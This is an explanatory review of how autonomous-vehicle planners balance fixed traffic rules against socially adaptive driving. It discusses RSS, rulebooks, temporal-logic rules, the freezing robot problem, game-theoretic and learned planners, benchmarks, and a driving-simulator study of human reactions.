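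The other rules also contain such judgements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring an AV to change lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust, but rejected this because it would block traffic in most societies. RSS therefore lets an AV make other drivers slow down a little. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as drawing a line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving, and calls both notions "fundamentally *social*". RSS also lets an AV with a green light assume that a person waiting at the crosswalk will stay on the sidewalk. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, the AV must be able to stop before it comes within about half a metre of someone standing in the road.

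### What the proof promises

The proof tracks the gap between two cars over time. They cannot collide while the gap is safe, so before any crash there must be a moment when the gap first becomes too short. If the follower then responds as the rule prescribes, either it stops in time or the gap becomes safe again. The same argument applies every time the gap becomes too short during the trip.

The proof holds only if the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than assumed, the AV's own brakes deliver the assumed rate, and its sensors measure the gap correctly. On ice the braking assumption fails unless the AV switches to other values, which RSS allows. The proof does not cover crashes that other people cause. A car surrounded by other cars on a highway cannot escape if one of them swerves, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that avoiding all such situations would mean staying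 in the parking lot. They claim that an AV that follows RSS will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if every road user followed it and the assumptions held. The proof also doesn't show that the AV will reach its destination, since a car that never moves satisfies the following-distance rule.

RSS can supervise any planner because it only checks what the vehicle does. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a system where a complex planner drives as long as the gap is safe. When the gap becomes too short, a simple controller takes over and carries out the prescribed response until there is a comfortable margin, and then the planner resumes. The complex planner could be a learned one that negotiates with other drivers, so a developer can combine adaptive driving with fixed safety limits.

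### Traffic law in temporal logic

RSS leaves out most of the traffic code. To give a planner rules about stop signs or overtaking, engineers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. A stop-sign rule might read:

always: if the car is approaching a stop sign, then it does not cross the line until it has stood still

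*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides each rule into a premise about the situation and a conclusion about what the car must do. Exceptions go into the premise, so the stop-sign rule could begin "if the car is approaching a stop sign and no police officer is waving it through". This works well for exceptions that were anticipated when the rule was written.

Basic temporal logic can express the order of events but not how long they last. A rule that drivers must signal for three seconds before changing lanes therefore requires metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into this form.

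Vague legal terms are harder to formalise. In a project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems formalised 111 German rules for highway driving. They wrote two versions of each rule, one to detect clear compliance and one to detect clear violations. At 100 km/h, for example, a 50-metre gap might clearly comply, a 10-metre gap might clearly violate the rule, and a 30-metre gap might do neither. This avoids making the law seem more precise than it is, but a planner still has to choose a distance.

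Formal rules can also conflict. Outside business and residential districts, Nevada requires drivers to signal for at least 300 feet before a turn. It also forbids them to travel more than 200 feet in a center turn lane before turning left. Software that treats entering that lane as a separate manoeuvre cannot satisfy both rules when it turns left. Most human drivers would leave the signal on and not notice the conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to find such conflicts in advance by modelling each rule as a small machine with a clock and running the machines together.

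When a conflict is unavoidable, a planner needs a score for how badly each option breaks each rule, not just a pass or fail. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) gets these scores from "robustness" measures, which turn a logical rule into a number. Under a limit of 45 km/h, for example, a car doing 43 could score +2 and a car doing 50, −5. For rules about other vehicles, such as keeping a distance, the planner calculates a separate score for each vehicle.

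### A delivery van beside a double line

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) described how NuTonomy's cars decided which rule to break. Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. One outcome is better than another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which it does better. Where the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and uses lower rules only to break ties.

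Suppose the lane in the van example has a double line on its left. Censi and colleagues analyse a very similar case with four paths. In the version below, when the AV stops, it stops at a proper distance from the van.

| Path | Stays blocked | Crosses the line | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | Yes | No | No |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line just far enough | No | Yes | No |
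| Cross the line and swing wide | No | Yes | No |

The rule against collisions ranks above everything else, so the AV can cross only if the oncoming lane is clear for long enough. Assume that it is. The outcome then depends on the order of the other three rules:

- If getting past comes first, the line second and clearance third, the AV squeezes past inside its lane.
- If getting past comes first, clearance second and the line third, it crosses the double line. It takes the narrower of the two detours because that path is shorter.
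- If the line and clearance both rank above getting past, it waits behind the van for as long as the van stays there.

Censi and colleagues used software for a research car to plan paths around a stationary vehicle under each of the first two orders, and the resulting paths matched the orders. All three orders are equally rule-based, and the second makes the AV cross a double line whenever it needs the room. Traffic codes differ on whether an obstruction excuses crossing the line.

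Iagnemma defends such rankings in Aptiv's *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some "Rule Breaking"*. He argues that an AV needs a hierarchy that includes common practice as well as traffic law, and gives the example of crossing a solid line to pass a double-parked truck. His other example, stopping at a green light for a jaywalker, is weaker because a green light gives a driver priority but doesn't oblige them to proceed when someone is in the way. RSS also requires the AV to stop there if it has room.

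A rulebook can also include local habits. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from data, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture, and ranking fixed safety rules above it. They write that the car could then adapt without ever compromising safety, but this is true only if the safety rules already exclude every dangerous pass. For example, if drivers in a city habitually pass vans with 30 centimetres to spare, a car that learns from them needs a higher-ranked rule about doors that might open.

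NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rarely needed ones such as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the rest of the order open to discussion. They thought regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

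Recent work makes the rankings more flexible. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing planners, includes "social interpretability" rules, which make a car's intentions clearer to others. It changes the order of its rule groups by situation, putting clear intentions first in some scenes and precaution first in others. This is closer to how people drive, but the designers must also specify how the car recognises each kind of scene. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) addresses uncertain outcomes, which matter when an AV cannot see whether a car is about to come round the bend behind the van.

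### The freezing robot problem

An AV can stall even if none of its rules requires it to wait. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this "freezing robot problem" in robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe and stops. Some writers also use the term for machines that yield to everyone, but the original problem comes from the prediction step.

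*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot that treats people's future paths as fixed will get stuck in a dense enough crowd, even if it knows those paths exactly. Many engineers had blamed uncertainty, because a robot that is unsure where people will go must keep clear of a large area around each of them, and in a crowd those areas soon cover the floor. But even with perfect predictions, each extra person takes up more of the floor, so the robot's best path gets worse until no free path is left. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder can be enough to force a detour, although they would have moved apart for anyone coming the other way.

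An AV can also freeze when it tries to merge into a line of cars travelling at 20 m/s with 35-metre gaps. Suppose the AV is 5 metres long and needs the shorter RSS distance, 22 metres, both in front and behind, so it needs a 49-metre gap. If it predicts that everyone will hold their speed, it will find no such gap however long it waits. But if one driver slows by 2 m/s, the gap reaches 49 metres after seven seconds. RSS allows the AV to signal and wait for a driver to do this. The AV freezes because its predictions leave out the driver's response.

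Trautman considered two remedies. The first was to assume that people will give way to whatever path the robot chooses, but he rejected this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He preferred to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, assuming that they all make some room for each other. If someone's movement plainly shows that they aren't cooperating, that evidence outweighs the assumption and the robot goes around them.

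He tested this in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, in 488 runs of this and other planners. With nearly one person per square metre, his best cooperative planner did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot whose planner assumed no cooperation hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Cautious planning is therefore not always safe, but a slow robot in a cafeteria is weak evidence of how often cars would have similar trouble.

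A learned planner can also freeze if it predicts fixed paths for other drivers, and a rule-based planner can account for their cooperation in its predictions. But cooperation is hard to include in a proof. RSS can guarantee a safe gap because it assumes only that other drivers stay within certain limits. Entering a short gap on the prediction that someone will make room requires a much stronger assumption.

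### The argument over rules

After a crash, investigators can replay a rule-based planner's log and find the constraint or ranking that produced its decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this essential, because if an AV kills someone, people need to know why. The log is less helpful when perception fails. If a neural network missed a cyclist, investigators may be able to confirm that the planner correctly applied its rules to a road perceived as empty, but they won't learn from the log why the network made the error.

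Proof can also reduce the driving needed to show that an AV is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and think the public will expect AVs to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take around 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Recorded traffic can't replace those miles, because the people in the recording would have reacted differently to a different car. A proof can cover an entire class of situations at once. Engineers still need road data to check its assumptions, such as how hard drivers brake, but that is a much smaller task.

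Rules also make it easier to assign blame. Under RSS, if one of two cars in a crash failed to respond as prescribed, that car is responsible. Courts may disagree, since RSS is one company's interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. A planner that prioritises avoiding blame may also cause more harm. Censi and colleagues simulated a car moving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, making a collision unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to slow down before impact. When the rulebook ranked at-fault collisions as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

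A car that learns from data how much space to leave still ends up with some minimum gap. Learning therefore doesn't avoid the choice that hand-written rules require, even if traffic law is too vague to program, as critics of rule-based planning argue. A written number at least lets a regulator or a cyclists' group see the choice and object to it.

Exceptions are a more serious difficulty. Ranking the rules helps because it can settle combinations that nobody foresaw, as in the van example, where the planner needed no special rule for delivery vans. But a planner cannot weigh something that none of its rules describes, such as an unusual hand signal from a road worker. Learned planners also struggle with events that are rare in their training data, and copying human drivers does not reliably teach them the law. Smirnova and colleagues added explicit sign rules to several existing planners,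 then used those planners' successful drives to train a learned planner. Its rate of obeying the sign and arriving rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. Hand-written rules can therefore be useful in training even if developers don't want them in the finished car.

Planners stall partly because their rules are strictly ranked, and robotaxis have also stalled on public streets. If staying behind the double line ranks above getting past the van, no delay can justify putting one wheel over the line. The usual alternative is to give each rule a weight and add up the scores, so that a long enough wait outweighs the line. But if safety is part of the same sum, a long enough wait can also outweigh a small risk to a pedestrian. Rulebooks allow a compromise in which safety stays strictly on top, while the line and the delay share a rank below it and are traded off by weight. The designers must then decide how many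 minutes of blocked traffic justify crossing a double line.

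## Socially adaptive planners and their results in simulation

A planner that expects every other car to hold its speed can wait at a busy merge indefinitely. To fix this, engineers have built planners that calculate how a driver will respond to the AV, estimate how much each driver cares about other people's progress, or learn from recordings of human traffic. They have tested these planners mostly on computers. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications, many on vehicles that share data, and found that evaluation was still concentrated in simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

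### Planning through the other driver's response

When a car noses towards the next lane, drivers in that lane often slow down. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that takes this into account by solving one optimisation inside another:

*a*\* = the *a* that maximises *R*ₐ(*x*, *a*, *h*\*(*x*, *a*))

*h*\*(*x*, *a*) = the *h* that maximises *R*ₕ(*x*, *a*, *h*)

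Here *x* is the current position and speed of both cars, *a* is a sequence of actions by the AV, and *h* is a sequence of actions by the human. The reward functions *R*ₐ and *R*ₕ score the outcome for the AV and the human. The lower line gives the human's predicted best response to any plan the AV might follow. The upper line gives the plan with the best outcome for the AV, taking that response into account.

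Suppose an AV can either stay in its lane or edge over the line in front of a human driver. The points below are invented.

| AV's plan | Human's points for holding speed | Human's points for slowing | Predicted response | AV's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0 | −3 | Holds speed | 0 |
| Edge over the line | −6 | −3 | Slows | 10 |

The response-aware planner edges out of its lane, whereas a planner that assumed the human would hold speed regardless would predict a near miss and stay in its lane.

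In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) describes the human's reward function as a weighted sum of features that engineers choose, such as the distance to the lane boundaries and to other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the weights that make the recorded driving of people in a simulator most probable. It assumes that people usually pick the action with the higher reward, and that the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward.

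In the example, slowing scores 3 points more than holding speed, so the odds that the driver slows are *e*³, or about 20 to 1. The nested formula treats the most likely response as certain. It therefore leaves out the one driver in 21 who holds speed, and a planner using it edges over however large the penalty for a close call. A planner that averaged over both responses would stay in its lane if its designers set that penalty above about 200 points.

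Sadigh and colleagues found that the planner produced tactics that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a human driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. Their user study suggested that real people respond as intended. But few drivers would consider blocking two lanes courteous. The formula accounts for custom or right of way only if engineers add them to the reward, so a planner can respond closely to other drivers without following any norm they share.

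The structure also favours the AV. It is a leader–follower game, in which the leader commits to a plan and the follower adjusts. In the crossing game, an AV that commits in this way always gets its turn, provided the other driver is paying attention.

Later work tackled that proviso. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, had the AV estimate a driver's style or attentiveness during the encounter, and act partly in order to find out. The reward for such probing has two parts:

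probing reward = (uncertainty about the driver before the action − uncertainty after it) + λ × progress towards the goal

An AV using this reward might inch forward at an intersection to see whether the other car slows. The researchers report that probing worked significantly better than just watching. In an example from Sadigh, the AV abandons a merge when it detects that the other driver is distracted.

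### Estimating how much a driver cares about others

Some drivers open a gap for a merging car and others close it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, explain the difference with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. They express it as an angle φ and assume that each driver maximises

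*U* = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

Suppose an AV is waiting to turn left across traffic. An oncoming driver who slows to let it through loses 2 points, and the AV gains 5. If the driver keeps going, both get 0.

| Orientation | φ | Utility of slowing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −4.9 | Keeps going |
| Egoistic | 0° | −2.0 | Keeps going |
| Prosocial | 45° | 2.1 | Slows |
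| Altruistic | 90° | 5.0 | Slows |

The choice changes at an angle of about 22°. An AV that sees the driver slow can infer that the angle is probably larger and start its turn.

In each cycle, the planner observes the other cars, updates its estimate of each driver's angle, sets an angle for the AV, solves for everyone's plans together, and carries out the first part of its own plan. To estimate a driver's angle, it predicts the path the driver would take at each candidate value and finds the prediction that best matches the actual path. To solve for the plans, it looks for a Nash equilibrium. Schwarting and colleagues chose this over a leader–follower game because on many roads it is unclear who leads. They consider the leader–follower game a better fit for a four-way stop, where cars go in order of arrival.

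They tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. The baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with that baseline, modelling the encounter as a game between egoists cut the mean squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the single angle that best fit the encounter cut it by 18%, and updating the angle during the encounter cut it by 25%. Because the errors are squared, a 25% cut means that a typical error shrank by about 13%. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of.

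It's less clear that the angle measures a driver's character. In the merge that the researchers describe in detail, the driver in the destination lane looks egoistic at two seconds, prosocial at five seconds as the gap opens, and egoistic again once the other car has merged. Character doesn't change that fast, so the angle may be a convenient summary of what a driver is doing at the moment, which is still useful for predicting the next few seconds. The drivers didn't take a psychological test, so there is nothing to check the estimates against.

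Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the labels are unfair because they judge drivers' ethics from their movements, and a driver who pushes in may be rushing to an emergency. Their planner instead counts how often a vehicle intrudes on space where someone else has the right of way, and learns to avoid doing so. In a driving simulator, it raised the minimum headway by 41.8% and average speed by 2.5%. The planner is closer to a written rule because engineers must define who has the right of way in each space.

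Other researchers use the same formula to set how considerately the AV itself drives. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Learn2Drive*, applied it to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. When they shifted weight from the car's own energy use to the flow of traffic, the average speed of the vehicles behind it rose by at least 38% in simulation. Liu and colleagues also cite work showing that attackers could exploit a car's prosocial tendencies.

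Courtesy can also reduce mobility. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five courtesy strategies and found that, in moderate and heavy traffic, altruistic vehicles had better safety but worse mobility than egoistic ones. Researchers are still developing planners of this kind. *A social-aware game-theoretic decision-making model for autonomous vehicle considering interaction styles* (2026) applies one to intersections without signals, where drivers' intentions are hardest to tell.

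### Learning from recorded drivers

A developer can also train a neural network to drive without modelling why people yield. Imitation learning adjusts the network until its output for a recorded scene matches what the human driver did. Reinforcement learning runs the network in a simulator and adjusts it to increase the reward it receives. Yang and colleagues also trained their contingent car on recordings of human drivers.

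Software that imitates human drivers learns unwritten norms, but it also learns rolling stops, and imitation doesn't explain which habits matter. Wang and colleagues add that people make different decisions in the same situation, so a network that copies behaviour transfers poorly from one setting to another. Some researchers hope to overcome these problems by improving how software models physical and social cause and effect. EPFL's *When self-driving cars become socially intelligent* describes "world models", networks that predict how a scene will develop and continually generate options, such as braking or changing lanes.

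Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *MPCFormer*, combined learning with an explicit model of how cars influence each other. Their planner keeps track of the AV and six vehicles around it. It works out each vehicle's next position from two components:

- **Physics.** A standard formula gives the effect of a car's own speed, acceleration and steering.
- **Influence.** A set of numbers describes how much each car's motion affects each of the others. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, produces these numbers from four seconds of recent movement, a local map and the AV's intended path.

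The planner then searches for the AV's best path while predicting how other drivers will react to it. It minimises a weighted sum of penalties for lost progress, discomfort and missing the target lane, and rejects any path that comes too close to another car's predicted position. The AV is the leader and the other drivers are followers, as in Sadigh's design. Computing a new plan takes less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

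The influence numbers make the model easier to inspect, since engineers can see which car it treats as important. But Hu and colleagues' example is worrying. When they altered the AV's future path so that it accelerated and changed lanes, ending up about 5 metres further along, the model predicted that the car in front would also travel about 4 metres further. They interpret this as the driver in front anticipating the manoeuvre. A simpler explanation is that people usually speed up because the car ahead has, and the network learned the association backwards. If so, the planner would predict that a slow car will get out of the way whenever the AV accelerates towards it.

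### A crowded exit on US 101

Hu and colleagues tested the planner in traffic that reacts by simulating a section of US Highway 101, where the AV had to make three lane changes in a short distance to reach an exit. They ran each planner 100 times in each of six conditions, which combined traffic at 40%, 60% or 80% of the road's capacity with normal or aggressive drivers.

The study compared MPCFormer with two other planners. One was a rule-based planner that combined the Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL, a lane-changing rule that accounts for how much braking a lane change would cause. The other was a reinforcement-learning planner from 2020. The table shows how often each planner made the exit and how often it crashed. In the remaining runs, it missed the exit.

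| Drivers and traffic | Rule-based: exit / crash | Reinforcement learning: exit / crash | MPCFormer: exit / crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, 40% | 39% / 17% | 72% / 19% | 96% / 0% |
| Aggressive, 60% | 31% / 23% | 69% / 22% | 94% / 0% |
| Aggressive, 80% | 29% / 22% | 56% / 32% | 90% / 2% |
| Normal, 40% | 49% / 13% | 82% / 12% | 99% / 0% |
| Normal, 60% | 49% / 16% | 76% / 16% | 95% / 0% |
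| Normal, 80% | 39% / 15% | 71% / 19% | 94% / 1% |
| **Average** | **39% / 18%** | **71% / 20%** | **95% / 0.5%** |

The abstract gives the reinforcement-learning planner's crash rate as 21.25%, which is its average over only four of the six conditions. The difference from MPCFormer is very large whether the average covers four conditions or all six. MPCFormer also reached the exit about nine seconds sooner than either of the other two planners.

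These results are good evidence that MPCFormer beats those two planners at this exit, but much weaker evidence that adapting beats following rules. The rule-based planner crashed in more than one attempt in six, so it poorly represents planners with a proper safety envelope, and Hu and colleagues kept the 2020 planner's original reward function and settings. MPCFormer also differs from its rivals in several ways: it plans seconds ahead, rejects paths that come too close to other cars, and models their reactions. The test can't show how much of the improvement came from modeling reactions. In the runs without a crash, the rule-based planner kept longer headways than MPCFormer in its tightest moments in three of the six conditions.

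Even 0.5% is a high crash rate by human standards. At that rate, a commuter who made such an exit twice a day would crash about once every hundred days. A hundred runs without a crash can't rule out a true rate as high as 3%.

### Sharing out risk and driving like a local

An AV that moves over to give a cyclist more room may come closer to a car on its other side. *Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner designed to handle such trade-offs. The paper uses "social sensitivity" to describe how a good driver protects a pedestrian first, even if this makes nearby vehicles slightly less safe, and attends to those vehicles once the pedestrian is out of danger. These decisions are difficult because several road users affect the ethical decision in distinct but related ways, according to the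 abstract reprinted on MindBlog (2025).

Agarwal (2025) reports that, across 2,000 traffic scenarios, the system cut overall risk by 26.3% and completed its tasks 13.9% faster. Risk fell by 51.7% for pedestrians, cyclists and others at high risk, but by only 8.3% for the AV itself, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Engineers introduce human-like driving technology for autonomous vehicles*. These reductions depend on how the researchers score risk, and would differ under another view of a driver's duty to cyclists.

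In a release from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), one of the researchers says that courts in different places assign liability differently, and that adjusting the system's weightings would let AVs "drive like locals". As its next step, the team is assembling a dataset of regional driving patterns and social expectations. But adjusting how much weight each road user's risk carries would capture only part of how locals drive. It might change how much room a car leaves when passing a cyclist, but it wouldn't teach the car to expect a Pittsburgh left, or that drivers at an unsigned Belgian crossing tend to favour the busier road.

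Formal rules are easier to transfer between countries. Smirnova and colleagues looked for foreign equivalents of 34 Russian traffic signs and found signs or markings with the same meaning for 84% of them in France, 91% in Germany and China, and 100% in Turkey. A developer can often keep the code that checks a rule and replace only the picture of the sign.

Informal norms have no such catalogue, so software has to learn them from local traffic. It may not need much data, since 20 observations were enough for the simulated agents of Lerer and Peysakhovich, but those agents only had to choose between two equally good conventions, whereas norms about gaps and merging vary by degree. The recordings used to train many planners also cover a very small area. Schwarting and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used recordings from US Highway 101, with Hu and colleagues using a stretch 640 metres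 long, so a planner trained on them has learned the customs of one American freeway. Hu and colleagues expect their method to extend to city streets but have not yet tried it there.

A developer who gathers local data must also choose which driving behaviors to copy. The developer can tell from the recordings how close people drive to cyclists, but not whether the cyclists mind.

### What traffic signs reveal about learned planners

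Most benchmarks reward a planner for arriving quickly and smoothly without a crash, which it can do while ignoring signs. Smirnova and colleagues built TrafficSignBench to test whether planners obey signs. When a turn is prohibited, the forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination. When the AV must yield, a line of cars sets off just as it approaches. The tests are closed-loop, meaning that the simulator moves the car as the planner directs and the planner must deal with the consequences. The 5,800 test scenes use fragments of real Moscow street maps.

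Smirnova and colleagues first tested four types of planner without the rules built in, then added constraints such as "brake hard before the stop line" and changed nothing else. The main score is the share of scenes in which the car both obeys the sign and arrives.

| Planner | Obeys and arrives, no sign rules | Obeys and arrives, rules added | Collisions, no sign rules | Collisions, rules added |
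|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model (hand-written) | 7.2% | 76.9% | 21.0% | 15.9% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 3.2% | 77.4% | 27.5% | 16.9% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.9% | 80.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 5.9% | 67.3% | 43.3% | 28.5% |

The learned planners scored low because they had no information about what the signs meant, and the hand-written planner did almost as badly for the same reason. The low scores are therefore not good evidence that learned planners tend to break rules. With the rules added, the best learned planner slightly outscored the hand-written one. Access to the rules affected scores far more than whether the planner was learned or hand-written.

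No type of planner performed best in every test. At the US 101 exit, reinforcement learning did much better than hand-written rules. In TrafficSignBench without sign rules, CaRL reached its destination more often than the Intelligent Driver Model (73.7% of scenes against 66.4%) and crashed equally often, while PlanT-2 arrived less often than either and crashed about twice as often. These rankings are a poor guide to whether a planner obeys signs. Across nine planners, the standard driving score had a weak negative correlation with obeying signs and reaching the destination, so a company that chose the planner with the best score could easily get one that ignored signs.

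A network can learn the rules through training. After PlanT-2 learned from successful drives by planners that had the rules, it broke the target rule in only 3.4% of scenes. In another 24.7%, it obeyed the sign but failed to reach its destination, often because it crashed or left the road on a difficult route. To confirm that it was using the signs, the researchers removed the signs' identity from the input in a sample of scenes, and its score on those scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%.

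The retrained planner did worst on rules that involve other people. It obeyed the rules and reached its destination in 90.8% of scenes with obstacles and restricted lanes, but in only 57.2% of scenes about priority. The original PlanT-2 with hand-written constraints achieved 82.6% on priority. Explicit constraints helped most with these rules, which are also the ones that most require a driver to respond to others. Yielding correctly requires judging what someone else is about to do, and the network learned this less well from examples than it learned to go round an obstacle.

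TrafficSignBench has no scene in which most drivers ignore the sign. A planner that copied a local custom of rolling through stop signs would lose points, regardless of what the drivers behind it expected.

### Adaptation inside a safety envelope

A hybrid design lets learned or socially adaptive software choose how to drive within fixed limits. The constrained planners in TrafficSignBench do this simply, letting the network drive until a traffic-sign rule overrides it. Engineers can also place a separate supervisor, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), over the planner. MPCFormer builds the limits into the planner itself, where the search discards any path that breaks them.

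"Hard constraint" can mean different things, however. MPCFormer must keep a minimum distance from where it predicts the other cars will be. If a driver doesn't react as predicted, the AV may satisfy the constraint and still hit their car, which may explain the crashes in 3 of its 600 runs. RSS instead calculates the gap from the worst behaviour that its designers consider plausible. That protects the AV when a social prediction is wrong, as long as the driver stays within the assumed limits.

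The difference shows in the merge where the AV faces 35-metre gaps and needs 49 metres to satisfy RSS. A planner that relies on predictions might start moving over at once, expecting the driver behind to brake. A hybrid with a worst-case envelope would work in stages:

1. The social planner picks the driver who seems most likely to make room.
2. The AV signals and moves towards the edge of its own lane, which is safe whatever that driver does.
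3. If the driver slows and the gap reaches 49 metres, the AV moves over.
4. If the driver doesn't slow, the AV stays in its lane and tries someone else.

Here the planner uses its prediction of a driver's character to choose whom to ask and when to give up, but not to judge whether the gap is safe. A wrong prediction therefore causes only delay.

The drawback is that the AV still needs more room than many human drivers would take. In dense traffic, another car may fill the gap before it reaches 49 metres, and socially adaptive planning can't help if the envelope is too large for the road. Designers can shrink the envelope by assuming that other drivers brake less sharply, but this reduces the protection it gives. Hybrid designs also leave open how to handle customs that break the law. An AV can't keep up with speeding traffic if its fixed limits include the speed limit, but without that limit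 the social planner may learn to speed.

### What simulated drivers leave out

A simulated driver follows the norms that a programmer gave it. In the left-turn test of Schwarting and colleagues, two oncoming cars were egoistic, the third was altruistic, and the AV turned in front of the third. The researchers had set those orientations, and the simulated drivers chose their actions by the same kind of formula that the AV used to infer their orientations. The test shows that the method works if real drivers choose their actions in that way. Their recorded merges are better evidence for the predictions, because real people were driving.

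Recordings have the opposite weakness: if the AV pulls in front of a recorded driver, that driver can't react. Hu and colleagues therefore built a reactive simulation designed to resemble the real highway. Its average speed was within 3% of the recorded value and its number of lane changes within 2%. Matching these averages and counts doesn't guarantee that an individual driver will respond realistically when a car pushes in, though, and a social planner exploits that response. The planner had also learned from recordings of the same highway, so the test couldn't show how it would cope with different driving habits.

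The other traffic in TrafficSignBench follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which responds to the vehicle ahead. The model doesn't account for a car signalling in the next lane, so these drivers don't deliberately make room for one. Planners that rely on courtesy will therefore do badly, and the simulation won't show any resentment that pushing in might cause among human drivers. Artificial maps pose a related problem. Smirnova and colleagues warn that testing on them can reward "fitting the generator rather than reading the sign". They used real maps to avoid this, but nobody has an equally simple remedy for artificial drivers.

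These simulated drivers also keep the same habits in every run, whereas real people can learn that a robotaxi always yields. A prosocial AV could therefore perform very well in thousands of simulated encounters, but other drivers could start taking its turn within weeks on a real street.

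## Experiments in which people meet fixed and adaptive vehicles

Unlike simulated drivers, people get confused by AVs, resent them and try to take advantage of them, so researchers have tested how people react to vehicles that behave in different ways. Yang and colleagues most directly compared adaptive and fixed driving, using the contingent, always-yield and never-yield cars they had built for a driving simulator.

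### Fifty New York drivers and three cars

The team recruited 56 New York City residents with US driving licences, and 50 finished the experiment. (The other six dropped out with motion sickness.) Each wore a virtual-reality headset, drove with a real steering wheel and pedals, and met each of the three cars at each of four crossings. The cars looked identical and came in random order. There were no traffic lights, and both cars faced a yield sign. The crossings differed in what the two cars did:

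- The car on the right turned left while the other went straight.
- Both cars turned left.
- Both cars went straight.
- The cars came from opposite directions and both turned left, so neither clearly had priority.

At the first three crossings, half of the participants always came from the right and the other half from the left.

After each encounter, participants rated their stress, relaxation and hesitance on five-point scales. The team analysed the 544 of 600 encounters in which the participant had noticed the other car. The table gives the difference between the contingent car's average rating and that of each of the other two cars.

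| Rating of the contingent car | Against always-yield | Against never-yield |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.49 lower | 0.78 lower |
| Relaxation | 0.55 higher | 0.90 higher |
| Hesitance | 0.39 lower | No real difference (0.02 higher) |

Differences of half a point to almost a full point are substantial on a five-point scale. But the contingent car did no better than the never-yield car on hesitance, contrary to Yang and colleagues' prediction. A driver facing a car that plainly won't stop knows what to do. "Not a lot of mental power needed," one participant said. The researchers conclude that a clear intention matters more than a familiar driving style when a driver is deciding whether to go or wait.

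Participants also rated how closely each car's behaviour matched ordinary traffic, on a scale up to 10. The contingent car averaged 8.27, the always-yield car 7.30 and the never-yield car 7.41. The contingent car's lead is statistically clear but small, since the type of car explains less than 4% of the variation in these ratings.

Yang and colleagues say the contingent car succeeded because it was familiar as well as responsive, but their interviews make it doubtful that familiarity helped. When participants reacted strongly against the never-yield car, the researchers asked whether they recognised its behaviour. All but two recognised it as normal New York driving. One gave it the maximum 10 for familiarity after an encounter that had left them very hesitant, unrelaxed and stressed. To find out whether familiarity helps, the team would have needed a fourth car that responded to people in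 an unfamiliar way.

### What the fixed cars did

The paper ends by calling for a shift from hand-engineered software to systems that learn to drive from data. The experiment can't support that recommendation, because neither fixed car followed the law on priority. The never-yield car drove on even when a participant had reached the crossing first. Of the 34 people who commented on it, 20 called it aggressive and 15 reckless.

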